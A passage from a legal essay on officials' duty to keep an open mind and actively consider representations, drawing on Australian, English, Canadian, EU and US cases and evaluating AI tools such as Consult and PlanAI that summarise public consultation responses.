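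Courts may also set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Thomas restated this principle in *Little Sisters*, and Justice Alito predicted in a concurring opinion that the states would rely on it next. They did, and a district court struck down the same exemptions on seven such grounds. It found, for example, no rational connection between the problem the departments had identified and their solution. The government's lawyers, Shumate, McArthur and colleagues, in *Reply Brief for the Federal Appellants*, accuse the judge of ignoring the departments' explanation and defying the Supreme Court's ruling. Deese (2026) reported in *Appeals court scrutinizes exemptions in Catholic contraception fight* that the Third Circuit was weighing the appeal in July 2026, and the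 court appears not to have ruled by early December. For now, the exemptions have been struck down because of flaws in the departments' reasoning, although the Supreme Court did not allow them to be struck down under the open-mindedness test.

Scholars disagree about whether the Supreme Court was right to drop the test. Levin reports the criticism of Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson, who argue that the order of the steps matters because officials become more committed to a rule the further they take it. They also object that the Court treated comments mainly as a form of notice and overlooked public participation. Levin agrees that the Court relied too heavily on the text, but he also has doubts about the test, because it could press officials to make changes merely to avoid losing a case. He would have preferred the Court to rely on the departments' responses to comments, which the challengers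 apparently did not fault.

Levin's solution is attractive for general rules, but giving reasons and responses cannot fully replace a willingness to be persuaded. A determined agency with good lawyers can answer every significant comment without reconsidering anything. This does little harm if only one result is reasonable, since a court that examines the reasons will probably catch an agency that chose another. It does more harm where the evidence would support either result, because the official's willingness to be persuaded may then determine the outcome. The evidence often would support either result in decisions about who gets one of a few available homes.

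### Holding a firm view with an open mind

Philosophers of education and knowledge have asked how firmly people can believe they are right while staying open to persuasion, though mostly without public officials in mind. In *Open-mindedness and Education* (1979), William Hare treats open-mindedness as a willingness to form and revise one's views in the light of evidence and argument. This is close to the disposition that courts look for in officials, and it sets no limit on how firmly a person may hold a view.

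Jason Baehr argues in *The Structure of Open-Mindedness* (2011) that accounts centred on revising beliefs leave out some cases. A judge who has no opinion before a trial can be open-minded, and so can a student struggling to understand an unfamiliar theory. For Baehr, an open-minded person is willing, and within limits able, to step outside her usual standpoint and take another one seriously. This account suits the housing officer, who had no view of the applicant until she saw the rating on the screen. She needs to be able to imagine the case as the letter describes it. Using the letter only to look for errors in the rating is narrower, and she could do it carefully without leaving the standpoint that the rating gave her.

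In *Reconciling Open-Mindedness and Belief* (2004), Jonathan Adler considers how someone can be open-minded about what she firmly believes. An officer who fully believes that an application is weak seems bound to think that any evidence in its favour is misleading, and so to have no reason to take it seriously. Adler answers that open-mindedness is an attitude towards one's own believing and need not involve doubt about the particular belief. The officer can be convinced that the application is weak and still recognise that she sometimes forms mistaken convictions, which gives her a reason to listen. Wayne Riggs develops a similar idea in *Open-Mindedness* (2010) and adds that a person who takes her own fallibility seriously will learn where she tends to go wrong and watch for it. An officer might notice, for instance, that she almost never questions a rating late in the afternoon.

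Adler and Riggs explain how officials with firm views can be open-minded, but the law requires more than a general admission of fallibility. An officer could sincerely agree that she makes mistakes and never look for one in the file in front of her. The applicant is entitled to have the officer consider whether she might be wrong about this application, so Hare's view of open-mindedness as a willingness to revise remains closest to the legal duty.

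### An illustration with numbers

A simple probability model shows how a decision-maker can hold a strong view and still keep an open mind. The figures are invented, and no official really works this way. In the model, the odds that one answer is right rather than another, after reading a piece of evidence, equal the odds before reading it multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is if the first answer is right as if the second is.

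Suppose an official is 90% sure that she should refuse an application, which means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of refusal. She then reads evidence that is 18 times more likely to exist if refusal is wrong than if it is right. The odds become 9 to 18, or 1 to 2, and her confidence in refusal falls to about 33%. An official who began at 100% would stay at 100% after reading the same evidence, because multiplying a zero chance of being wrong by 18 still gives zero.

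| Confidence in refusal before the evidence | Confidence after it |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 33% |
| 99% | about 85% |
| 99.9% | about 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

"Cromwell's rule" is statisticians' name for the advice to avoid starting with a probability of 0% or 100%. It refers to Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

The official who began at 99% will still refuse, even though she gave the evidence the weight it deserved. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring her down to about 23%. An observer can therefore learn very little about whether her mind was open from the fact that her decision stayed the same after the first piece.

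Keeping an open mind takes more than avoiding certainty. If an official is only 90% sure that refusal is right, but treats every applicant's letter as equally likely to arrive whether refusal is right or wrong, no letter will change her estimate. An official does much the same if she admits that the software makes mistakes but explains away whatever contradicts it.

The model also allows a decision-maker to lean strongly towards a view because of a reliable tool. Suppose the housing officer starts out thinking that low priority is equally likely to be right or wrong. The software gives the "low priority" label to 90% of the applicants who should have it and to 10% of those who should not. The label is therefore nine times as likely if low priority is right as if it is wrong, and she should become 90% sure that it is right. A human colleague with the same record would justify the same confidence.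 Her mind remains open as long as the letter about the violent former partner can still lower her confidence to 33%.

In her case, the letter should lower the officer's confidence in low priority even further. The applicant explains why she left the box about domestic abuse blank, and the software may have rated her low partly because of that blank. If so, the letter is both evidence for higher priority and a reason to trust the rating less. In the extreme case, where the explanation makes the rating worthless, the officer should return to even odds before counting the letter, and would end up about 5% confident that the applicant is low priority.

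### Counting the same fact twice

An officer who is open to persuasion can still go wrong by counting the same fact twice. Suppose the form shows that an applicant is sleeping in a friend's spare room, and the software lowered her rating because of it and labelled her low priority. The officer sees the label and is 90% sure it is right, which is odds of 9 to 1. The officer then reads about the spare room in the file and judges that fact three times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by three gives 27 to 1, so the officer is now 96% sure. But the label already reflected the spare room, so the officer should have stayed at 90%.

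When she reads the letter, her odds of low priority fall from 27 to 1 to 27 to 18. She is still 60% sure, so she keeps the rating. Without the double counting, she would have been 33% sure and would probably have changed it. Nobody could fairly accuse her of having a closed mind, because the letter cut her confidence from 96% to 60%. A claimant would do better to challenge her reasoning than to allege predetermination.

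The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An officer who knows about double counting may assume that the software has already allowed for the violence, and so give the letter no weight. If it hasn't, she stays at 90% even though neither she nor the software has counted the letter. To avoid both mistakes, she needs to know which facts went into the rating and where the other papers in the file came from. A colleague's note that agrees with the software adds nothing if the colleague wrote it after seeing the score.

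## What counts as considering information

An officer's willingness to change her view does not help the applicant if no one opens the letter about the violent former partner. Courts therefore consider both officials' attitude to the material and what they do with it. Many courts require active consideration, which means engaging with the substance of relevant material, not just noting that it arrived. The term comes from Australian cases, but courts elsewhere have arrived at similar requirements in other ways.

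### The minister who left the letters unread

In the early 1990s, developers on Hindmarsh Island in South Australia wanted a bridge to the mainland. Aboriginal groups asked the federal minister, Robert Tickner, to protect the area under a heritage Act. The Act let him do so only after he had "considered" a report from a person he appointed and any representations attached to it, and he could not delegate this. The report arrived on 8 July 1994 with more than 400 representations, and the next day he banned work on the bridge for 25 years.

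Tickner had read the report but not the representations. His staff had faxed him a few, but the rest were in his office in Canberra while he was in or near Sydney. An adviser had gone through the representations and told him that the report reflected them adequately. In a briefing, a government agency had advised only that the submissions had to be "received and acknowledged".

In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia upheld a ruling that set aside the minister's ban, partly because the public notice inviting representations had been too vague and partly because the minister had not considered the representations. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a representation "involves an active intellectual process directed at that representation". Justice Kiefel wrote that the minister had to attend to the facts and arguments in the representations and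 appreciate who was making them before he could sift them and decide how much weight each deserved. The government argued that the matter was urgent, but she replied that it had largely caused the shortage of time itself by appointing the reporter late.

Later cases applied the same idea to ministers who had the papers but spent too little time on them. Donnelly's *A Critique of Carrascalao* (2018) discusses a minister who cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on both cases. The court held that this was too short for an active intellectual process. A large volume of material does not excuse an official from considering it. Mondaq's *You really must properly read your government briefs* describes a Queensland minister whose proposals had drawn 3,602 submissions. He insisted in court that he had read submissions before signing, but the judge found that he had failed to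 consider them.

### How much engagement the law requires

The High Court of Australia's *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) shows what an official must do with representations and what she need not do. According to Dunlop, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs [2022] HCA 17*, the plaintiff was a South Sudanese citizen who had come to Australia in 2006 on a humanitarian visa. In 2017 a court sentenced him to 12 months in prison for two assaults, and the government cancelled his visa. The law let him argue that there was "another reason" to restore it. He wrote that he would face persecution, torture and death if Australia sent him back.

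The official who refused the man's request did not decide whether Australia's international obligations forbade his return, reasoning that he could apply for a protection visa and that other officials would assess the danger then. A majority of the court accepted this. Justice Edelman titled his dissent "A sentence of death", as Honnery (2022) notes in *Justice deferred*.

Four of the seven judges explained the duty in a joint judgment. The official must "read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations", and the effort required depends on their length, clarity and relevance. She need not consider a claim that nobody has clearly made and that does not clearly arise from the papers. She may also leave a claim to be examined in another procedure, as the official in this case did.

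The housing officer could not rely on that last permission by assuming that the software had taken the violence into account. The official in *Plaintiff M1* identified the claim and pointed to a real procedure that would deal with it, but no other procedure would examine the housing applicant's letter.

### Consultation and the equality duty

English courts have developed a similar requirement for consultations. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), parents challenged a council's plans to close schools. The judge adopted four requirements proposed by the parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley. An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides. An authority that has already settled its plans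 can give reasons and allow time, but it cannot honestly meet the other two requirements.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014). Central government had cut the money for helping poorer households with council tax, a local property tax, and Haringey consulted residents on passing the cut on to those households. Its documents implied that this was unavoidable and did not mention the alternatives the council had rejected, such as raising the tax, reducing services or spending its reserves. The court declared the consultation unlawful but did not order a new one. Residents were unlikely to argue for options they did not know about, so the council had little chance of hearing arguments that might have changed its mind.

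The public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to have due regard to matters such as eliminating discrimination, applies even when nobody has made representations. In *R (Brown) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), a disabled woman relied on an earlier version of the duty to challenge a programme of post office closures. The court rejected her claim, but held that authorities must perform the duty "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind", and that ticking boxes was not enough.

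A later claim succeeded because important information had not reached the minister. The government had decided to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live in their own homes, and transfer the money to local authorities. The Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* reports that the Court of Appeal found the consultation adequate but the equality duty breached. Disabled people had been able to explain what closure would do to them. The minister may have been open to persuasion, but officials had not drawn her attention to the possible harm or to her legal duties. The court's principles, set out in *Bracking and Others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013), require officials to be "rigorous in both enquiring and reporting", and not merely tell a minister what she wants to hear.

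The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland records that, after the claimants won, the department reconsidered and again decided to close the fund. Two disabled claimants argued that the minister still lacked adequate information, but the High Court rejected their challenge in 2014.

### The duty in Canada and the European Union

*Baker v Canada*, in which an immigration officer's hostile notes tainted a refusal, also concerned how officials considered the applicant's case. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. The Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness did not entitle her to an interview, because she could put her full case in writing and have officials consider it. But it found the refusal unreasonable because, although the notes mentioned the children, the officials had not been "alert, alive and sensitive"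 to the children's interests.

The main EU case is *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university had imported a microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which depended on whether a European manufacturer made an equivalent. The European Commission consulted a group of experts, followed their opinion that an equivalent existed, and refused the exemption. The Court of Justice held that procedural guarantees matter all the more when an EU institution has a margin of judgment. These guarantees include a duty "to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case".

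The Commission had breached that duty. It told the court that it always followed the group's opinions because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the group's members knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography, the fields in which the university meant to use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. An official who always follows one source has examined a case only as well as that source has. For officials who rely on software, the case also raises the question of what the duty to inquire requires them to find out about the tool.

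### Considering a matter and giving it weight

These courts distinguished the duty to consider a matter from the weight it should receive. They mostly left the weight to the official, and none of them told the official what to decide.

A court must first decide whether the official had to consider the matter. Some statutes list the relevant matters. Where a statute does not, Australian courts follow *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986) and require an official to consider a matter only if the Act's subject matter, scope and purpose imply that she must. She may lawfully consider or leave out many other matters.

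Once the official has considered a relevant matter, she can decide that it counts for little. Lord Hoffmann said in *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995) that a planning authority could even give a relevant matter no weight, as long as the result was not irrational. The housing officer may therefore read the letter, accept that the former partner has found the applicant, and still keep her at low priority because other applicants are in more immediate danger. A court could not overturn that decision just because it thought it harsh.

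A written record may not show whether an official considered a matter and gave it no weight, or never considered it at all. Australian judges have tried to distinguish the two. Under a test that the law firm Gadens quotes from a case about a health minister, an official must give "genuine consideration" to each matter the law requires them to consider, and a cursory mention made only to cast the matter aside is not enough.

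*Baker* does not fit this scheme neatly, because the court told officials to give children's interests "substantial weight". If judges can say how heavily a factor must count, they partly decide the case. The same court drew back three years later in *Suresh v Canada* (2002), explaining that *Baker* did not authorise judges to reweigh the factors. The officials in *Baker* had lost because they had failed to weigh an obviously important factor properly.

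### Does "active" consideration let judges decide the merits?

Critics of the Australian test have a similar worry about the word "active". A judge who dislikes a decision can almost always find some point that the official could have thought about harder. If she may then rule that the official's engagement was not active enough, or not "proper, genuine and realistic", she can overturn the decision without admitting that she disagrees with it.

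The four judges in *Plaintiff M1* warned that such phrases could become "a kind of general warrant" to scrutinise the merits of any decision. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia repeated that courts may use the phrases, but not as an invitation to review the merits. The courts say that the test concerns what the official did with the material, and that an official who passes it may reach any rational conclusion.

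The Independent Living Fund case is some evidence for that reply, since the government lost in court, reconsidered and reached the same result. Another example is *Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2021), in which Mr Justice Holgate of the High Court quashed the transport secretary's approval of a new dual carriageway through the World Heritage Site. He did so partly because the minister had not compared the proposed open cutting with two alternatives that would have cost £264 million and £578 million more. The judge stressed that he was not deciding whether the road should go ahead. According to a later *Save Stonehenge* judgment, the minister reconsidered and approved the road again.

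The reply is convincing where the evidence concerns what the official physically did, as when the papers were in another city. It is weaker where the only evidence is a thin paragraph of reasons. The judge then has to infer from the quality of the writing how hard the official thought, and a conclusion that surprises the judge will tend to look like one that nobody thought about. This danger is real, but abandoning the test would be worse for applicants, because an official could then satisfy the law just by acknowledging receipt of their letters.

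### When a summary is enough

Ministers cannot read everything, and the law does not require them to. The main Australian case on their use of summaries is *Peko-Wallsend*, which arose from a claim to Aboriginal land in a uranium-rich part of the Northern Territory. A commissioner recommended granting the land. His report understated the harm to a mining company, Peko, partly because Peko had not told his inquiry exactly where its deposit lay. Peko then wrote to the government to correct the report. A new minister approved the grant after reading a departmental brief that left the correction out.

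The High Court held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs thought a minister could reasonably rely on his department's summary, and said that nobody could complain if the summary omitted something insignificant. But if it omitted a material fact that the minister had to consider, he had not considered that fact, and his decision could not stand. Justice Brennan added that a minister's ignorance of such facts "does not protect the decision".

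The English Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion in a case about kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety that ministers had banned from medicines and food. According to Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, the claimants thought the ministers had not known that a leading authority, Professor Ernst, opposed the ban and had published an analysis supporting his view. The department argued that its civil servants knew, and that the law treated their knowledge as the ministers' own. The court rejected that argument, holding that ministers must themselves know enough to take everything legally relevant into account, though they need not know every detail. The challenge still failed, because the minister who signed the order on medicines had learned from his briefing that Ernst disagreed and had seen a summary of Ernst's objections.

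Australian judges attribute a department's knowledge to its minister, which seems to contradict the English ruling. The difference matters little here, because they also attribute the department's mistakes to him. In either country, if officials leave out of the brief a material fact that the law requires the minister to consider, and he decides without it, his decision is unlawful.

In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the US Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. A statute entitled the agents to a "full hearing", and they alleged that he had relied entirely on his staff and had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but he did not mean this literally. Examiners could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse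 it, but the Secretary had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified his order. The Supreme Court therefore allowed the agents to try to prove their allegation. When the case came back in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, read the written arguments and talked to his staff, and the Court declined to ask how much he had read.

*McQueen* has now stated the Australian rule more fully. The government had cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, an American. His representations, which included a handwritten plea and letters from his partner and children, came to 213 pages with other relevant papers. The minister read a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, adopted the draft as his own, and refused to revoke the cancellation. The draft falsely stated that he had considered the documents McQueen submitted.

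Two lower courts ruled for McQueen. They reasoned that his papers were meant to persuade, and that a reader might form quite a different impression from his handwritten plea than from a summary. All seven High Court judges rejected the lower courts' view of the law, although five accepted that the originals might leave a different impression. The court held that a minister may read only the summary if it is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". McQueen had not identified any error in the summary, or any argument whose force it failed to convey.

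A decision-maker may rely on a digest unless the statute requires her to read the originals, but the digest must be accurate and include every fact and argument that the law requires her to consider. A summary cannot adequately convey some material, such as photographs, which Chief Justice Black mentioned in *Tickner*. An earlier court had also warned that a summary may weaken an argument. If the digest refers her to a particular document, she must at least consider whether to look at it, although two of the judges in *McQueen* doubted that this step would always matter.

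Holgate applied the same approach in *Save Stonehenge*. He accepted that the minister could rely on a sufficient précis to learn about the ancient monuments that the road would affect. But the précis in this case did not contain enough information for the minister to assess the effect on each monument, which was the other reason Holgate quashed the approval.

The rule does more to protect the facts in a person's representations than their persuasive force. Two of the judges in *McQueen* said that a difference in tone or emotional impact would not by itself show a failure to consider the representations. That is defensible for a minister with a department to run, but people in McQueen's position often have little except tone and detail to distinguish them from others who are also remorseful.

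### Whether a score can stand in for the file

A risk score also compresses a file, but it leaves out much more than a brief does. The minister in McQueen had 13 pages of facts and arguments to consider, whereas a housing officer who sees only "23 out of 100" has none. The score is more like the assurance Tickner's adviser gave him about documents he had not seen, except that the officer cannot question a score as Tickner could have questioned his adviser.

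So even an accurate score cannot replace a letter that the officer must consider. In this case the objection is simpler, because the software never processed the letter. A brief that omitted the applicant's account of the violence would fail Chief Justice Gibbs's test, and so would a score that omits it. A machine-written summary is harder to judge, because it describes what people said and may look just like a civil servant's brief.

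A number sometimes contains all the information a decision-maker has to consider. If the council's scheme awards points for time on the waiting list, the officer can rely on a correct total without adding up the dates herself, because the scheme requires her to consider only the total. She can't rely in the same way on a number that condenses a judgment about need. Suppose the software turns five years of rent records into a low score for reliability. The score reflects three missed payments, but not that the applicant missed them because she was paying for a hotel room to hide from her partner. If the scheme requires the officer to consider why people fall into arrears, she has to go back to the file.

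The housing officer also has less excuse than a minister for relying on a substitute for the original. Justice Brennan based his rule partly on "the press of ministerial business", and the courts assumed that experienced staff had read the originals. The officer has a two-page letter on her screen that nobody else has read. She may have hundreds of applicants, and a council could reasonably use software to put her files in order, but somebody with the power to change this applicant's priority has to read the letter.

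## Relying on machine summaries of what people have said

Public consultations give officials the most reason to rely on machine-written summaries. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. No minister or planning committee could read that many responses, and the law lets decision-makers use a summary if it contains every material fact.

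### How a point can disappear

Suppose a council proposes 300 homes on a field and receives 4,000 responses, mostly about traffic, school places and the view. Only one person, a retired farmer, mentions flooding. He writes that the drain under the lane blocks in wet winters, that the lower half of the field has flooded three times since 2012, and that the official flood map does not show this flooding.

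Staff who work by hand usually read a sample of responses, agree a list of themes, and then go through every response marking the themes it contains. Tools built on language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly follow similar steps:

1. The model extracts themes from the responses, often in batches. It may list the blocked drain, or treat it as a detail of a general complaint about the site.
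2. The software condenses the list by merging similar themes, perhaps from hundreds to 15. The drain may end up under "pressure on local infrastructure", along with roads, schools and surgeries. Officials then edit and approve the list.
3. The model goes through all 4,000 responses again and assigns each one to themes on the approved list. It tags the farmer's letter "infrastructure", which is correct.
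4. The software counts the tags. The summary reports that 600 people, or 15%, raised infrastructure.
5. An official chooses which responses to open. If she reads ten of the 600 at random, she has less than a 2% chance of reading the farmer's.

The council still does not know about the flooding, even though every step has worked as intended and a test would find no error in how this letter was tagged.

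### Trials of Consult

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built a tool called Consult. Makinson and colleagues tested it on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials reviewed the themes before Consult used them to label the responses. Six officials then checked the labels, taking a median of 23 seconds per response, and left 60% unchanged.

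The evaluation's main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found with the share of the software's themes that the reviewer accepted. A score of 1 means complete agreement. If the software tags a response with themes A and B, and the reviewer thinks it contains A, B and C, the score is 0.8. Consult averaged 0.76, and the order of the most common themes hardly changed after the officials' corrections.

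The results were worse for points outside the list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to record a negative tone, but they also used it for points missing from the list. When they looked back, they found that Consult had included most of these points in a longer list and dropped them when condensing it.

A larger trial used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. In that trial, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The evaluation concluded that Consult's tagging was at least as good as a human process.

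That comparison is biased toward the software, because reviewers started from Consult's tags and changed what they disagreed with instead of tagging the responses from scratch. If one reviewer adds a theme and another removes a different one, each reviewer's tags are closer to Consult's than to the other reviewer's. But on responses that came through a campaign website, two reviewers initially agreed with each other slightly more than with Consult.

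The benefits trial also did little to test rare points. Its comparison of theme rankings left out any theme that Consult or the reviewers found in fewer than 5% of responses, on the grounds that these would affect the overall interpretation less. That is sensible for measuring opinion, but it would exclude the farmer's flood. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", meaning that they made a real point outside the list. The evaluation cites this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, though it amounts to roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 responses that single reviewers checked.

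The government has also used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that this took about two hours and cost £240, plus 22 hours of checking by experts. The review team also read stakeholders' responses in detail. That is a good safeguard for evidence from a water company, but it may not cover a response from a retired farmer. In July 2026 the tool had a waiting list, and the UK government promised in *Consult* (2026) that it would be fully rolled out across departments in 2027.

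### A tool that looks for rare points

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built a consultation analysis tool that lists rare points, labelled "golden insights", separately from themes. According to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the model extracts themes in several independent runs, each with the responses in a different random order, and another process merges the results. Officials then review both lists against a random sample of responses. The model assigns a theme to a response only if most of its runs agree.

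When researchers and the software independently identified themes, the software found 124 of the researchers' 165, or 75%. The test did not separate rare themes from common ones. In live use, officials corrected the software's lists, and the software had found 90% of the 749 rare points on the final versions. But officials read only a sample of the responses to large consultations, so a rare point that both they and the software missed would not count as a miss.

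A live project, a call for evidence on cutting emissions at ports, came closer to a real test. It drew about 34 responses per question, and the team read them all. They recorded no rare points that the software had missed, although they had seen its list beforehand. This is encouraging, but a rare point is much easier to find among 34 responses than among 4,000.

The department also worked out how many responses officials should sample. In its example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, reading 120 responses gives a 95% chance of seeing every theme, assuming each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A random sample of 120 of the council's 4,000 responses would have a 3% chance of including the farmer's.

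### PlanAI and the local-plan pilots

The University of Liverpool developed PlanAI with the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. The software summarises each submission separately, then produces an overall report. PlanAI's developers explain in Green, Lord and colleagues' *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that a second model compares each summary with the original, and the software revises the summary until the two agree. The overall report cites individual submissions, so an officer can trace a point back to its source.

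The developers write that they designed the tool so that it cannot miss key points. Their evidence cannot establish this, and two of the tool's safeguards could remove something important. One filters out harmful content, including mentions of self-harm, but a resident might mention self-harm to explain what a proposal would do to her. The other deletes personal information before summarising. If the farmer identified the flooded land by his own address, the summary might lose the location.

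The trial in January 2025 covered three live consultations with 320 submissions. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* reports that the councils described the job as more than three days' work for a team of officers. PlanAI did it in 16 minutes. The closest comparison is with the 18.5 hours that planners spent writing summaries, though unlike PlanAI they did not also write an overall report. The planning service compared the two sets of summaries and found no noticeable difference in quality. The software sometimes included points that the planners had left out, but the developers gave no count of omissions on either side. In another comparison, in Berragan's *Evaluation of Summaries*, a language model judged which summary was better and usually chose the software's.

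Residents and planning professionals in focus groups worried that the software would miss key points, and many thought that approving the summary of their own submission would reassure them. Green, Lord and colleagues note in *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that most did not know planners already sent people their summaries to check. According to *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post from England's housing and planning ministry, MHCLG, the service has since added an instant check that lets people correct the summary before they submit their comments.

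This is probably the best safeguard in any of these projects, because the farmer knows better than anyone what his letter was about. If the summary said only that he objected on infrastructure grounds, he could restore his point about flooding. He has no such control over the overall report, where his summary is one of thousands.

In 2026 the ministry paid for further trials in Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%. Some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the software. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, the software attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. Officers checked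 the outputs, but the ministry did not give an error rate or say how many points were lost.

It did stress that PlanAI does not weigh views. That leaves the judgement to officers, but it also means the software will not flag a single comment that, if true, could rule out a site.

### What the official must do about the flood

The official who decides on the field does not have to read all 4,000 responses, but she does have to know that someone has reported flooding there, because flooding bears on whether to build homes. She also needs enough detail to judge whether the report might be true. If she reads only that "15% of respondents raised infrastructure", she has not considered the farmer's report, however willing she is to change her view.

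A larger random sample would not solve the problem, because she would have to read 3,800 of the 4,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one. Staff could realistically read them all. At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds, this would take about 26 hours, although those reviewers were checking tags on mostly short answers. At the transport officials' rate of one to five hours per 100 responses, it would take 40 to 200 hours. A council could divide the reading among several officers and tell them to pass on any new fact about the site.

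If the council uses software, it can ask a narrower question of each response: does this person report flooding on or near the field, and what exactly do they say? The software then doesn't condense anything, and officers can trace every "yes" to a letter. The council can prepare similar questions about heritage, protected species and other matters it knows are relevant. To catch points nobody thought to ask about, officers need a list of rare points and time to read it. They could also test the software by mixing a few invented reports with copies of real responses and checking whether it finds them. None of the British trials did this.

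*Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* tests whether language models keep details relevant to public safety when they summarise long documents such as judges' sentencing remarks. In one set of results, accuracy was about 93% for shoplifting and 84% for terrorism. Tests of a summarising tool should therefore use the kind of fact that matters to the decision, because a tool that reliably keeps complaints about parking might still omit a report of a blocked drain.

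Once the official has the letter, she can ask a drainage engineer about it and compare it with the flood map. She may conclude that the farmer is wrong, or that a wider pipe would solve the problem. But she can't dismiss his report just because only one person made it, since the number of responses is some evidence of how widely people hold an opinion but almost no evidence of whether a field floods.

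English courts enforce this duty. In *West Dulwich Action Group v Lambeth*, a case about a low-traffic scheme in south London, the High Court held that the council had acted unlawfully. According to Local Government Lawyer, the decisive point was the requirement to consider consultation responses conscientiously.

### Objections written by AI

People increasingly use the same technology to write to public bodies. English councils report growing numbers of AI-written comments on planning applications and local plans, according to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. Some are far too long and cite policies or court cases that do not exist. Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (2026) reported a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints at Newport City Council in Wales.

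*AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarised a Guardian report on the same problem across British public bodies. An organisation of council lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times as long, and that the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Wiltshire's council was considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. American agencies have a similar problem in their market research, and *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that a government-wide effort to deal with it was taking shape.

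Councils are more likely to use summarising software when letters are longer, and invented facts make officers less inclined to believe a claim that only one person makes. Counting objections also becomes less useful, because one campaigner can produce hundreds of them in different words. A response might also contain instructions meant to manipulate the model that analyses it, a risk the Department for Transport has been testing for.

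The Planning Advisory Service has asked AI companies to keep comments on a local plan to 400–600 words per policy and not to invent sources. Lord (2025), in *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*, suggests using PlanAI's instant summary to check that a human is submitting the comment. That would discourage automated mass submissions, but it would do little to show whether a comment is true. The farmer's field floods whether or not he used a chatbot to turn his notes into a letter. The greater risk for him is that the chatbot leaves the flooding until page 140, because officials have less of a duty to find a point that nobody has made clearly.

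### Language models in American rulemaking

American agencies are considering language models for more than summaries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) indicated in 2025 that it might use AI to help read and respond to public comments (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*). According to the National Law Review, the agency's inventory of AI projects lists a tool to process comments and identify "substantive material", though the tool had not yet been deployed at the time. If such a tool failed to identify a farmer's comment as substantive, the comment might never reach an official.

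ProPublica found that the Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini model. An official told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes these plans, describes another tool, SweetREX, that could choose regulations to abolish, analyse public comments and draft the final rule. Human oversight would be at the agency's discretion.

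It is unclear how far agencies have put such plans into practice, and contributors to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, consider agencies' actual use of AI a matter of substantial public interest. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (July 2026), Newhouse reported concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warned in August that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

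### Must a human do the considering?

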